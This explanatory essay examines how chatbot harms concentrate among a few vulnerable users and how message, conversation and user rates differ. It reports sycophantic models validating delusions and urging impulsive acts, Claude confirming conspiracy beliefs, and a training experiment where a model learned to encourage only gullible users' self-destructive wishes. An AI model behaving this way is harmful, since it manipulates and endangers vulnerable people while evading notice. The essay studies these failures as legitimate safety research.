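# Concentration of Chatbot Harms Among a Small Share of Vulnerable Users

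## What it means for chatbot harm to be concentrated

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which play a friend, partner or fictional character. People use chatbots for work and study, and many also use them for company or help with their mental health.

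Most conversations with chatbots do no harm. But clinicians, journalists and plaintiffs have described users who developed delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), came to depend heavily on a chatbot, or killed themselves after months of exchanges with one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusion or a suicidal crisis.

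Chatbot harm is concentrated when a small share of users suffers a large share of it. An average describes users' risk well if they all face the same small risk, but it describes almost nobody if one user in a hundred suffers half the harm. In that case, a chatbot that is safe for the typical user may still be dangerous for that one. It is hard to tell how concentrated the harm is, partly because researchers use "harm" to mean several different things.

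### Distress, bad responses, outcomes and causes

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is thinking of ending his life. His message is a harm marker, or sign of distress. It is evidence about him, and he might have written the same words to a friend. If the chatbot replies badly, for instance by describing methods, that is a bad response whether or not he later comes to harm. If he later attempts suicide, that is an outcome. The chatbot caused the outcome only if, without the chatbot, he would not have made the attempt, or would have made it later or less seriously.

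Any of these can occur without the others. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. Of the 29 on chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested models on written vignettes or benchmarks. Such tests show that chatbots can give inappropriate replies, but they don't measure how those replies affect people, who may follow bad advice or ignore it. Morrin and colleagues point out that a person can also deteriorate without receiving any unsafe messages, through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from other people. They also doubt that anyone can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Users in very different mental states can write similar things, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

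Studies do not always follow these distinctions when they name their measures. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users in crisis, including an elderly widow and a young man, and counted red flags in the replies. Its "high-intensity harm rate" is the percentage of trials with at least five red flags, with ten trials for each combination of persona, platform and crisis stage. For companion apps, the rate ranged from 30% to 100% when the persona had suicidal thoughts, and from 70% to 100% when the persona was planning suicide. These are alarming rates of bad responses, but they are not rates of harm, because no real users were involved.

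Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing, meaning that symptoms began or worsened while the person was using a chatbot. The similar phrase "AI psychosis" suggests that the cause is settled. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and to contradict medical advice. The case includes distress, a bad response and a bad outcome, but a substance had induced the mania, and no one can know how that week would have gone without the chatbot.

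### Sycophancy

In many of the worrying replies, the chatbot agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. A sycophantic chatbot may confirm a user's mistaken sum or emerging delusion.

Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems. They first train a base model on raw text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Later, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to score well on that prediction, called the reward, which favours agreement if the raters like it.

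Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight, e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the untrained model agrees 30% of the time and that agreeing answers have twice the average weight of correcting ones. After training, it agrees in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%, of cases. The training amplifies an existing tendency to agree, so a model that never agreed before training would still never agree afterwards.

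Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

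However, training on raters' approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through each stage of training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger, preference-trained models wrote much of the fine-tuning text, so raters' preferences may have influenced the small models before the preference stage.

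The source of sycophancy may depend on its kind. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model deferred to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B"). The habit of dropping a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with further training. This second habit looks closer to what happens when a distressed person argues with a chatbot, though a multiple-choice quiz is very different from such a conversation. On this evidence, training on approval can produce or worsen sycophancy, but it is not the only source.

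Training on approval can also make a chatbot more agreeable to some users than to others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users of a therapy-style chatbot (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of the users were gullible or over-dependent and rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from context. It encouraged their self-destructive wishes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not whether any company's product behaves this way.

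### Exposure and vulnerability

Epidemiologists have long asked why some groups fall ill more than others. Diderichsen, Hallqvist and Whitehead (2018), in *Differential vulnerability and susceptibility*, separate two mechanisms. A cause of disease may be more common in one group, or the same amount of it may do that group more damage. For chatbots, the first is a difference in exposure: how many messages, conversations or hours a person has. The second is a difference in vulnerability: how likely a given amount and kind of use is to harm that person. (Diderichsen and colleagues call the second "susceptibility" and keep "vulnerability" for a broader idea that includes exposure. For chatbots the narrow sense is handier, because it keeps the two mechanisms apart.)

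In their example, well-educated Danish men who had more than 28 drinks a week had 577 more cases of alcohol-related disease per 100,000 person-years than those who had 14 or fewer. Among men with little education, the difference was 866, about 50% larger, although they drank similar amounts.

The effects of heavy use and vulnerability can multiply. If harm rises in proportion to use, someone who uses a chatbot ten times as much as the typical user, and is five times as likely to be harmed in each hour of use, runs fifty times the risk. Such people would be rare if heavy use and vulnerability were unrelated, but the two are probably related, because illness may cause heavy use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, find it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.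 Diel and colleagues cite a study of 3,843 adolescents at two points in time, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

This makes it easy to credit a chatbot with too much. Diderichsen and colleagues recommend a method for splitting a gap between two groups into its parts, and invented figures for psychiatric crises show how it works:

| | Crises per 100,000 light users | Crises per 100,000 heavy users | Share who are heavy users |
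|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10 | 20 | 5% |
| Ill | 100 | 300 | 20% |

Ill people have 140 crises per 100,000 and well people 10.5, a gap of 129.5. Of that gap, 90 would remain if everyone were a light user. Another 9.5 arises because heavy use harms ill people more, and would exist even if they were no more likely than well people to be heavy users. The remaining 30 arises because ill people are more likely to be heavy users. Only 1.5 of that 30 would exist if heavy use harmed them no more than it harms well people, and the other 28.5 comes from the greater harm it does them. So about 70% of the gap has nothing to do with heavy use. A doctor who compared ill heavy users (300) with well light users (10) would see a thirtyfold difference and could easily blame the chatbot for all of it.

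### Who counts as vulnerable

Researchers usually use "vulnerable" to describe minors, people with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and people who are lonely or isolated. These groups face different risks. In the simulated chats of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the chatbot could endanger users prone to psychosis by reinforcing unusual beliefs, and users with insecure attachment by deepening their dependence. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, also finds that the level and form of risk differ between groups, and criticises earlier work for treating users as a uniform population.

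Membership in the vulnerable group also changes, sometimes within a week. The man Shah and Morrin describe had been unwell for about that long. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She had been using a chatbot intensively while short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. She had no history of psychotic illness, so a list of users diagnosed with psychosis would not have included her.

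Because users move in and out of crisis, the share counted as vulnerable depends on the period measured. If 1% of users are in crisis in any given month, each crisis lasts a month, and nobody has two, then 12% of users have a crisis over a year, and either figure can fairly describe the size of the vulnerable group.

### Measuring concentration

The concentration of chatbot harm can be measured as the share of all harm that falls on the p percent of users at highest risk. Criminologists measure the concentration of crime across places in the same way. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) describes a made-up town with ten places and 100 crimes, where the worst place has 22 crimes and the worst three have 57. An even spread would give 10 and 30. Disease can be more concentrated. *The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk* (Valberg, Stensrud and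 Aalen, 2018) models illnesses that 1% of people get in their lifetime. The 10% of people at highest risk accounted for between 26% and 65% of cases, depending on how strongly the illness ran in families.

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users. For 10,000 of them, the chance of serious harm in a year is 1 in 100, and for the rest it is 1 in 10,000. The first group would suffer about 100 cases a year and the second about 99, so the 1% of users at highest risk would bear about half of the serious harm.

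How concentrated harm appears depends on how users are ranked. *Methods to promote equity in health resource allocation* distinguishes curves that rank people by the health variable itself from curves that rank them by another variable, such as income. Chatbot users are often ranked by amount of use, and the top 1% by use may bear much less of the harm than the top 1% by risk.

Rare events can also look concentrated when everyone's risk is the same. Bernasco and Steenbeek imagine ten places with one crime each, then delete five crimes at random. Half the places now have all the crime, although nothing about the places has changed. Similarly, the 199 cases above must fall on at most 0.02% of the million users, even if all users face identical risk. We therefore can't infer concentration from the fact that a tiny fraction of users suffered all the suicides. The informative figure is the share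 of harm that falls on a group that could have been identified beforehand.

### The average as a weighted mean

An average rate of harm is a weighted mean of the rates in each group:

overall rate = sum of (group share × group rate)

For the imaginary chatbot the sum has two terms:

high-risk users: 0.01 × 1% = 0.01%
everyone else: 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0099%

The overall rate of harm is 0.0199%, or about 1 in 5,000. Half of the harm occurs among users whose own risk is 1 in 100, but the overall rate alone doesn't show this.

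The average risk can fall while the risk to vulnerable users rises. Suppose an update halves the risk for most users but raises it from 1% to 1.4% for the vulnerable group. The overall rate falls to just under 0.019%, an apparent improvement of about 5%, while cases in the vulnerable group rise from 100 to 140. Separate rates for each group, or an average over the worst-off users alone, would show the increase if the developer could tell which users were in each group.

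Before releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at aggregate measures such as ratings and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Even if the company had measured serious harm directly, it would still have had difficulty detecting it in a trial of that kind. At the rates of the imaginary chatbot, 10,000 test users would include about 100 vulnerable people, among whom we would expect one case a year.

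## Counting harm per message, per conversation and per user

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by the number of messages, conversations or users. The choice of denominator can change the rate more than tenfold for the same events. It also affects whose experience the rate describes, because a rate per user counts everyone once, while a rate per conversation counts someone with 200 conversations 200 times.

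### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate both as a share of users and as a share of messages:

| Harm marker | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
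| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |

In the last row, the message figure covers a wider category than the user figure, so the two aren't comparable. All six figures count signs of distress, not outcomes or harm that ChatGPT caused. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can change them a lot because the events are so rare. Its detection system also raises some false alarms and misses some real cases.

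ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even small percentages represent many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts them into about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of an unhealthy attachment and 1.2 million whose conversations suggested suicidal plans. These groups overlap, so the total could be as low as 1.2 million, if one of the larger groups included everyone in the other two, or nearly 3 million, if nobody belonged to more than one.

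The period also matters, because people move in and out of crisis. Over a year, the share with signs of psychosis or mania could be anything from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to 3.6%, if different people did each week. This makes it hard to compare OpenAI's estimates with ordinary health statistics. Platformer cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a year and includes people who told nobody, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week and includes only people who typed something explicit to ChatGPT. We therefore can't infer from the gap whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

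A company that publishes its own figures can also choose the unit. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI reported signs of psychosis and mania both as a share of users and as a share of messages. If it had reported only the share of messages, they would have looked seven times rarer.

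### What the two rates have in common

The share of messages and the share of users are connected by simple arithmetic:

message share = user share × relative message volume × flagged fraction

Here, flagged users are those with at least one message that shows the sign in question. Relative message volume is the average number of messages they send divided by the average for all users. The flagged fraction is the share of their messages that show the sign. For psychosis and mania, 0.01% = 0.07% × relative message volume × flagged fraction, so the last two terms multiply to 1/7. For emotional reliance, they multiply to 1/5.

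Many combinations give 1/7. The flagged users may write as much as anyone else, with signs of psychosis or mania in one message out of seven. Or they may write ten times as much as the average user, with signs in one message out of 70. The first group would be ordinary users who talk to ChatGPT largely about their delusions or while manic. The second would be very heavy users who talk to it about everything. The difference matters to anyone who suspects that heavy use drives the harm, but the published figures fit both equally well. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the average number of messages that flagged users send.

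We can at least estimate the number of flagged messages per flagged user. According to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, more than 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly 25 messages per user per week. One seventh of 25 is 3.6, so the average user with signs of psychosis or mania sent three or four flagged messages a week. This estimate is rough because OpenAI rounds to the nearest hundredth of a percent. A message share reported as 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, which would mean about two to six flagged messages a week.

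The figure of 3.6 is also an average, so it doesn't show how flagged messages are distributed among flagged users. If 99 of them sent one flagged message each and the hundredth sent 261, the average would still be 3.6, but a psychiatrist would probably most want to know about the hundredth.

For suicide, the same division gives 1/3. That is too high for the wider category of explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, because presumably more than 0.15% of users show such signs, and dividing by a larger user share would give a smaller ratio.

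Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The share of total time spent in those long sessions depends on how often they happen. If the average is 15 minutes and 2% of teenagers have three-hour sessions, those sessions would take up about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT if each of these teenagers had one every day, but under 1% if they had one a month.

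The company also found that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Some of them would have stopped anyway. Because this is a rate per conversation, it could mean that every teenager follows about half of the reminders, or that about half of the teenagers follow all of them and the rest follow none.

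### How risk adds up over many conversations

A small risk per conversation can become a large risk per person. Suppose that each conversation has a probability p of going badly, for instance because the chatbot encourages a delusion. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p. If conversations are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes badly is

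1 − (1 − p)^n

If each conversation independently has a 0.1% chance of harming the user, the chance of at least one harm is about 1% after ten conversations and 63% after 1,000. Someone who has three conversations a day reaches 1,000 in eleven months.

The formula assumes that every conversation has the same risk of harm and is independent of the others, which is wrong for chatbots in several ways. People differ in their risk, as the previous section described. One person's conversations also resemble each other, because someone in a manic episode on Monday is usually still in it on Tuesday. A chatbot with a memory can carry a subject from one chat into the next. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that context from past conversations might help ChatGPT respond to people who are struggling. Finally, a bad conversation can lead some people to stop using the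 chatbot and others to talk to it all night.

The effect can be very large. The table compares two imaginary chatbots, each with one bad conversation in every thousand. With the first, every user faces a 0.1% risk in each conversation. With the second, 1% of users face a 10% risk in each conversation and the rest face none.

| Conversations per user | Users with at least one bad conversation, equal risk | Users with at least one bad conversation, concentrated risk |
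|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

After 1,000 conversations each, most users of the first chatbot have had at least one bad conversation, but those users have had only 1.6 on average. With the second chatbot, one user in a hundred has had bad conversations, about a hundred each. A developer who knew only the rate per conversation couldn't tell the two chatbots apart. The first is much more dangerous if a single bad reply can do serious damage, while the second is worse if the damage comes from weeks of repeated encouragement.

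The unit also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health. Suppose a similar update cuts the risk of a bad conversation from 0.1% to 0.035% for everyone. Among people with ten conversations, the share who have at least one bad conversation also falls by 65%. Among people with 1,000, it falls from 63% to 30%, a cut of about half. Among people with 5,000, it falls only from 99% to 83%, even though they have far fewer bad conversations than before.

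### How extra traffic lowers the rate

The rate of harm per conversation can fall without anyone being safer. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, 990,000 about computer code and 10,000 about personal troubles. If 100 of the personal conversations go badly and none of the coding ones do, the overall rate is 100 per million. If the coding traffic then doubles and nothing else changes, the total rises to 1.99 million conversations and the rate drops to about 50 per million, but a conversation about personal troubles still has a 1 in 100 chance of going badly.

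OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that the longer people have used ChatGPT, the more often they turn to it and the more kinds of task they bring to it. If most of the added messages are routine, the share of messages that show distress will shrink even when the number of people in distress stays the same.

Extra messages about code don't dilute a per-user rate, but new users can. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, about 400 million more than a year earlier. If none of the new users showed signs of psychosis or mania, the weekly rate would have fallen from 0.07% to under 0.05%, with the same 560,000 people affected. If the rate had held steady at 0.07%, the number affected would have grown to 840,000. A company can therefore honestly report a falling or unchanged rate when the number of people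 in trouble has not gone down.

### Bad health advice in donated conversations

Most outsiders can't compare harm per message, per conversation and per user on real data, because companies rarely publish all three counts for the same users. To get such data, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used a crowdsourcing platform to pay 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555, from 754 donors, were about health.

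Another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then scored each of ChatGPT's replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on its estimates of how likely the advice was to do harm, how severe the harm would be and how good the warnings were. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT offered to plan a severely malnourished user's diet without suggesting that they see a doctor. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

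Most conversations did well, with a median score of 6. Between 21% and 26% were high-risk, depending on the country. Yet between 52% and 62% of the people who had asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. Putting the four countries together, the same high-risk conversations give four quite different rates:

| Counted among | Number | Share high-risk, or with a high-risk conversation |
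|---|---|---|
| All donated conversations | 202,590 | 1.7% |
| Health conversations | 15,555 | 22% |
| All donors | 1,252 | 35% |
| Donors who asked about health | 754 | 57% |

The judge scored only health conversations, so the first and third rates are minimums. Even so, the highest rate is more than thirty times the lowest.

The 57% would be higher if risk were spread evenly. Donors who asked about health had an average of 21 health conversations. If each conversation independently had a 22% chance of being high-risk, someone with 21 conversations would have a more than 99% chance of at least one high-risk conversation.

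Much of the difference comes from uneven use. The median donor in this group had only five health conversations, for which the formula gives 71%. If the less active half were spread evenly between one and five conversations, about 50% of them would have had a high-risk conversation. In the more active half, the figure would be between 71% and 100%, so the figure for the whole group would be 60% to 75%.

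That is still a little above 57%. The rest of the gap is probably due to clustering, meaning that some people have many high-risk conversations and others few or none. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about managing a particular condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information, and a person with a chronic illness is likely to ask about it repeatedly. However, these numbers don't prove clustering, because an even more uneven spread of use could account for the whole gap.

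The uneven use also means that the 22% rate per conversation mostly reflects what happened to the more active half of donors, who had at least 88% of the health conversations. It describes them much better than it describes the less active half.

Conversations also vary in length, and because the worst reply sets the score, a long conversation has more chances to fail than a short one. If each reply had a 5% chance of scoring 3 or lower, a conversation with three replies would be high-risk 14% of the time and one with ten replies 40% of the time. This could help explain why the high-risk rate rose in all four countries with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in India from 11% to 29%. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, but that result is based on few conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less or keep people talking for longer, but say they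 can't isolate the cause with their data. The trend doesn't contradict the improvement that OpenAI reported, because the company measured single responses in difficult mental health conversations against its own guidelines, whereas this study scored whole conversations about every kind of health question.

All of these rates count bad responses, and nobody checked whether the donors followed the advice or came to any harm. The judge was a language model rather than a doctor. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. This is some evidence against false alarms, though knowing that a reply has been labelled dangerous may make a reader quicker to see a fault in it. Only a quarter of the 128 conversations involved encouragement of unhealthy behaviour or of reliance on ChatGPT, the failures closest to the delusions and suicides in the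 news. The donors were crowdworkers willing to sell their chat histories, and in India and Pakistan most were young men, so the rates don't apply to whole countries.

More than half of the people in the study who asked about health received at least one bad reply. If serious harm from such replies nevertheless falls on only a few people, that must be largely because of who those people are or how often they receive bad advice.

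Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined the first possibility by rescoring some of the conversations. A model extracted lasting facts relevant to health, such as illnesses, habits and money worries, from each person's earlier conversations. The judge then used this profile to assess whether the same replies were safe for that particular user. They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 people, whose conversations had already looked riskier than average.

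With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country, and from 29% to 45% overall. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Fitness advice changed the most, by 26 to 30 points. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting, which the judge first considered nearly harmless. But the user had mentioned surgery on the small intestine in an earlier conversation, so the exercises risked a hernia.

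The size of this increase is less certain than its direction. Under the second set of instructions, the judge had to look for vulnerabilities and could take a point off the score for highly vulnerable users, so some drop was almost guaranteed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the judge also rated harm as more likely and more severe on scales whose wording had not changed. The deduction therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the same judge made those ratings using the same profile, and a model that has just listed someone's illnesses may rate advice as dangerous when a doctor would accept it. Having a panel of clinicians score a sample with and without the profiles would be a better test.

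## What the logs of deployed chatbots show

Usage logs can show whether a small group of users accounts for most signs of trouble, but only if they link each conversation to the person who had it. OpenAI has published one study of this kind, on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a large study that analyzes each conversation separately. Hundreds of people have since donated their complete chat histories to academics.

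### Emotional cues among heavy voice users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined a randomised trial with an analysis of logs from Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. Each day, starting in late 2024, OpenAI's researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages. They counted anyone who made the list as a "power user" for the rest of the study, even if that person later used ChatGPT less. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

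A language model then checked the conversations for emotional cues, using 25 classifiers (yes-or-no tests). No human read the conversations. Five of the classifiers covered broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If a conversation matched a theme, the model ran related tests from the other 20, which were narrower, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

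Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and some classifiers more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues measured how often each classifier flagged the conversations of each of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, most of these users had less than 1% of their conversations flagged, or none. The top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few people had more than half of theirs flagged.

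Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use. That seems right within this group of 6,000, but everyone in it was already an extremely heavy user. A tenth of the group is 600 people, and ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time. If each of the 600 had 100 emotional conversations a month, they would have 60,000 in total. If one in a thousand of the other users had a single emotional conversation a month, they would have about 400,000. So we can't tell from the study how much of the emotional conversation on ChatGPT comes from people like the 600.

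The 600 users in the top tenth may also differ from one classifier to another. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people whom ChatGPT most often calls by pet names may not be the ones who most often seek comfort. With 25 classifiers, all 6,000 users could in principle be in the top tenth for at least one. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how much the lists overlap.

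Most of the cues are also weaker evidence of trouble than talk of suicide or a delusional claim. They include mentioning a personal problem and using affectionate language, such as telling ChatGPT "Thank you for being here." A single cue flags the whole conversation, so long conversations produce more false alarms. When the researchers corrected for this in their trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern was similar.

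The cues do seem to reflect how users feel about ChatGPT. About 400 of the users had also answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. Heavy use alone was a poor predictor of considering ChatGPT a friend. Among all 4,076 survey respondents, power users were only slightly more likely than the comparison group to do so, and most people in both groups did not.

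Phang and colleagues also looked at whether emotional use grew over time. About half of the power users had at least 14 days of use, and for each of them the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small number of users showed a clear rise.

This is some evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become more emotionally involved over time. But people entered the study on one of their busiest days on ChatGPT, perhaps during a bad week, and many would have returned to their usual use anyway. Others may already have been so involved when the study began that there was little room for an increase. Where emotional use increased, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged it or something had happened in the person's life.

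### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, conversations in which the user left moral judgments to Claude, and conversations in which the user let Claude make important personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential", with the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user truly values or does next.

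A small model first removed conversations that were irrelevant to these questions, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and validating a questionable belief is moderate. Confirming a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or making up information is severe. Opus 4.5 also rated the user's apparent vulnerability, attachment to Claude and dependence on it, and how much they treated it as an authority.

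| What the model detected | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

"Actualised" means that the user's words suggested the distortion had occurred. Some people adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. In cases of action distortion, people typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it.

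This is about as close as a transcript comes to showing an outcome. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. But some of the cases rated severe may not be. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, so the model could still have rated many moderate cases as severe. When the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, a few such errors can change the estimate a lot.

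Risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations therefore greatly understates the risk Claude poses to someone asking about their marriage. But the riskiest topic doesn't necessarily produce most of the cases. If relationships and lifestyle made up 5% of conversations, the risky ones among them would be 0.4% of all conversations. Software development could contribute nearly as many because it is so much more common.

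How much a conversation's topic matters also depends on what counts as a risk. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, found broadly similar rates of flagged turns across the main types of conversation. Its flags included possible factual errors and overconfidence, which are common when people look things up. Still, a small share of conversations contained much of the risk.

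Bad replies also tend to come in runs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, a research collection. When one reply contained a risk factor, the next was more likely than usual to contain the same one. Different risk factors also tended to appear in the same reply. These conversations aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that a flagged conversation often contains more than one bad reply.

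In the Claude data, disempowerment potential was more common among users who seemed more vulnerable, attached or dependent. Conversations with this potential were also more likely to lead to actual disempowerment if the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This fits the idea that harm falls mainly on vulnerable people, but the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript. If a man says that intelligence agents are following him and Claude agrees, the model may rate him as vulnerable because of the belief that Claude confirmed. Long conversations also give more opportunities for both signs of vulnerability and bad replies. The evidence would be more convincing if a separate rater judged each person's vulnerability from earlier conversations.

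Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgment against their own values, often with signs of regret.

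A company that relies on ratings will learn about some of the harm that users notice, but someone a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain. The ratings come only from people who choose to give them, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Sharma and colleagues found that risk is concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, but their study can't show whether a few people account for most of the flagged conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, the sample contains about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential. These could have come from 1,140 people or from 100 people with about 11 each. The researchers analysed single transcripts to protect users' privacy, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can infer.

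### How unevenly people use chatbots

Donated histories do link conversations to people. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The median person had about 106 conversations, and the average was 244. A quarter of participants had 34 or fewer, and another quarter had 283 or more. The most active quarter therefore had at least 56% of all the conversations, while the less active half had at most 15%.

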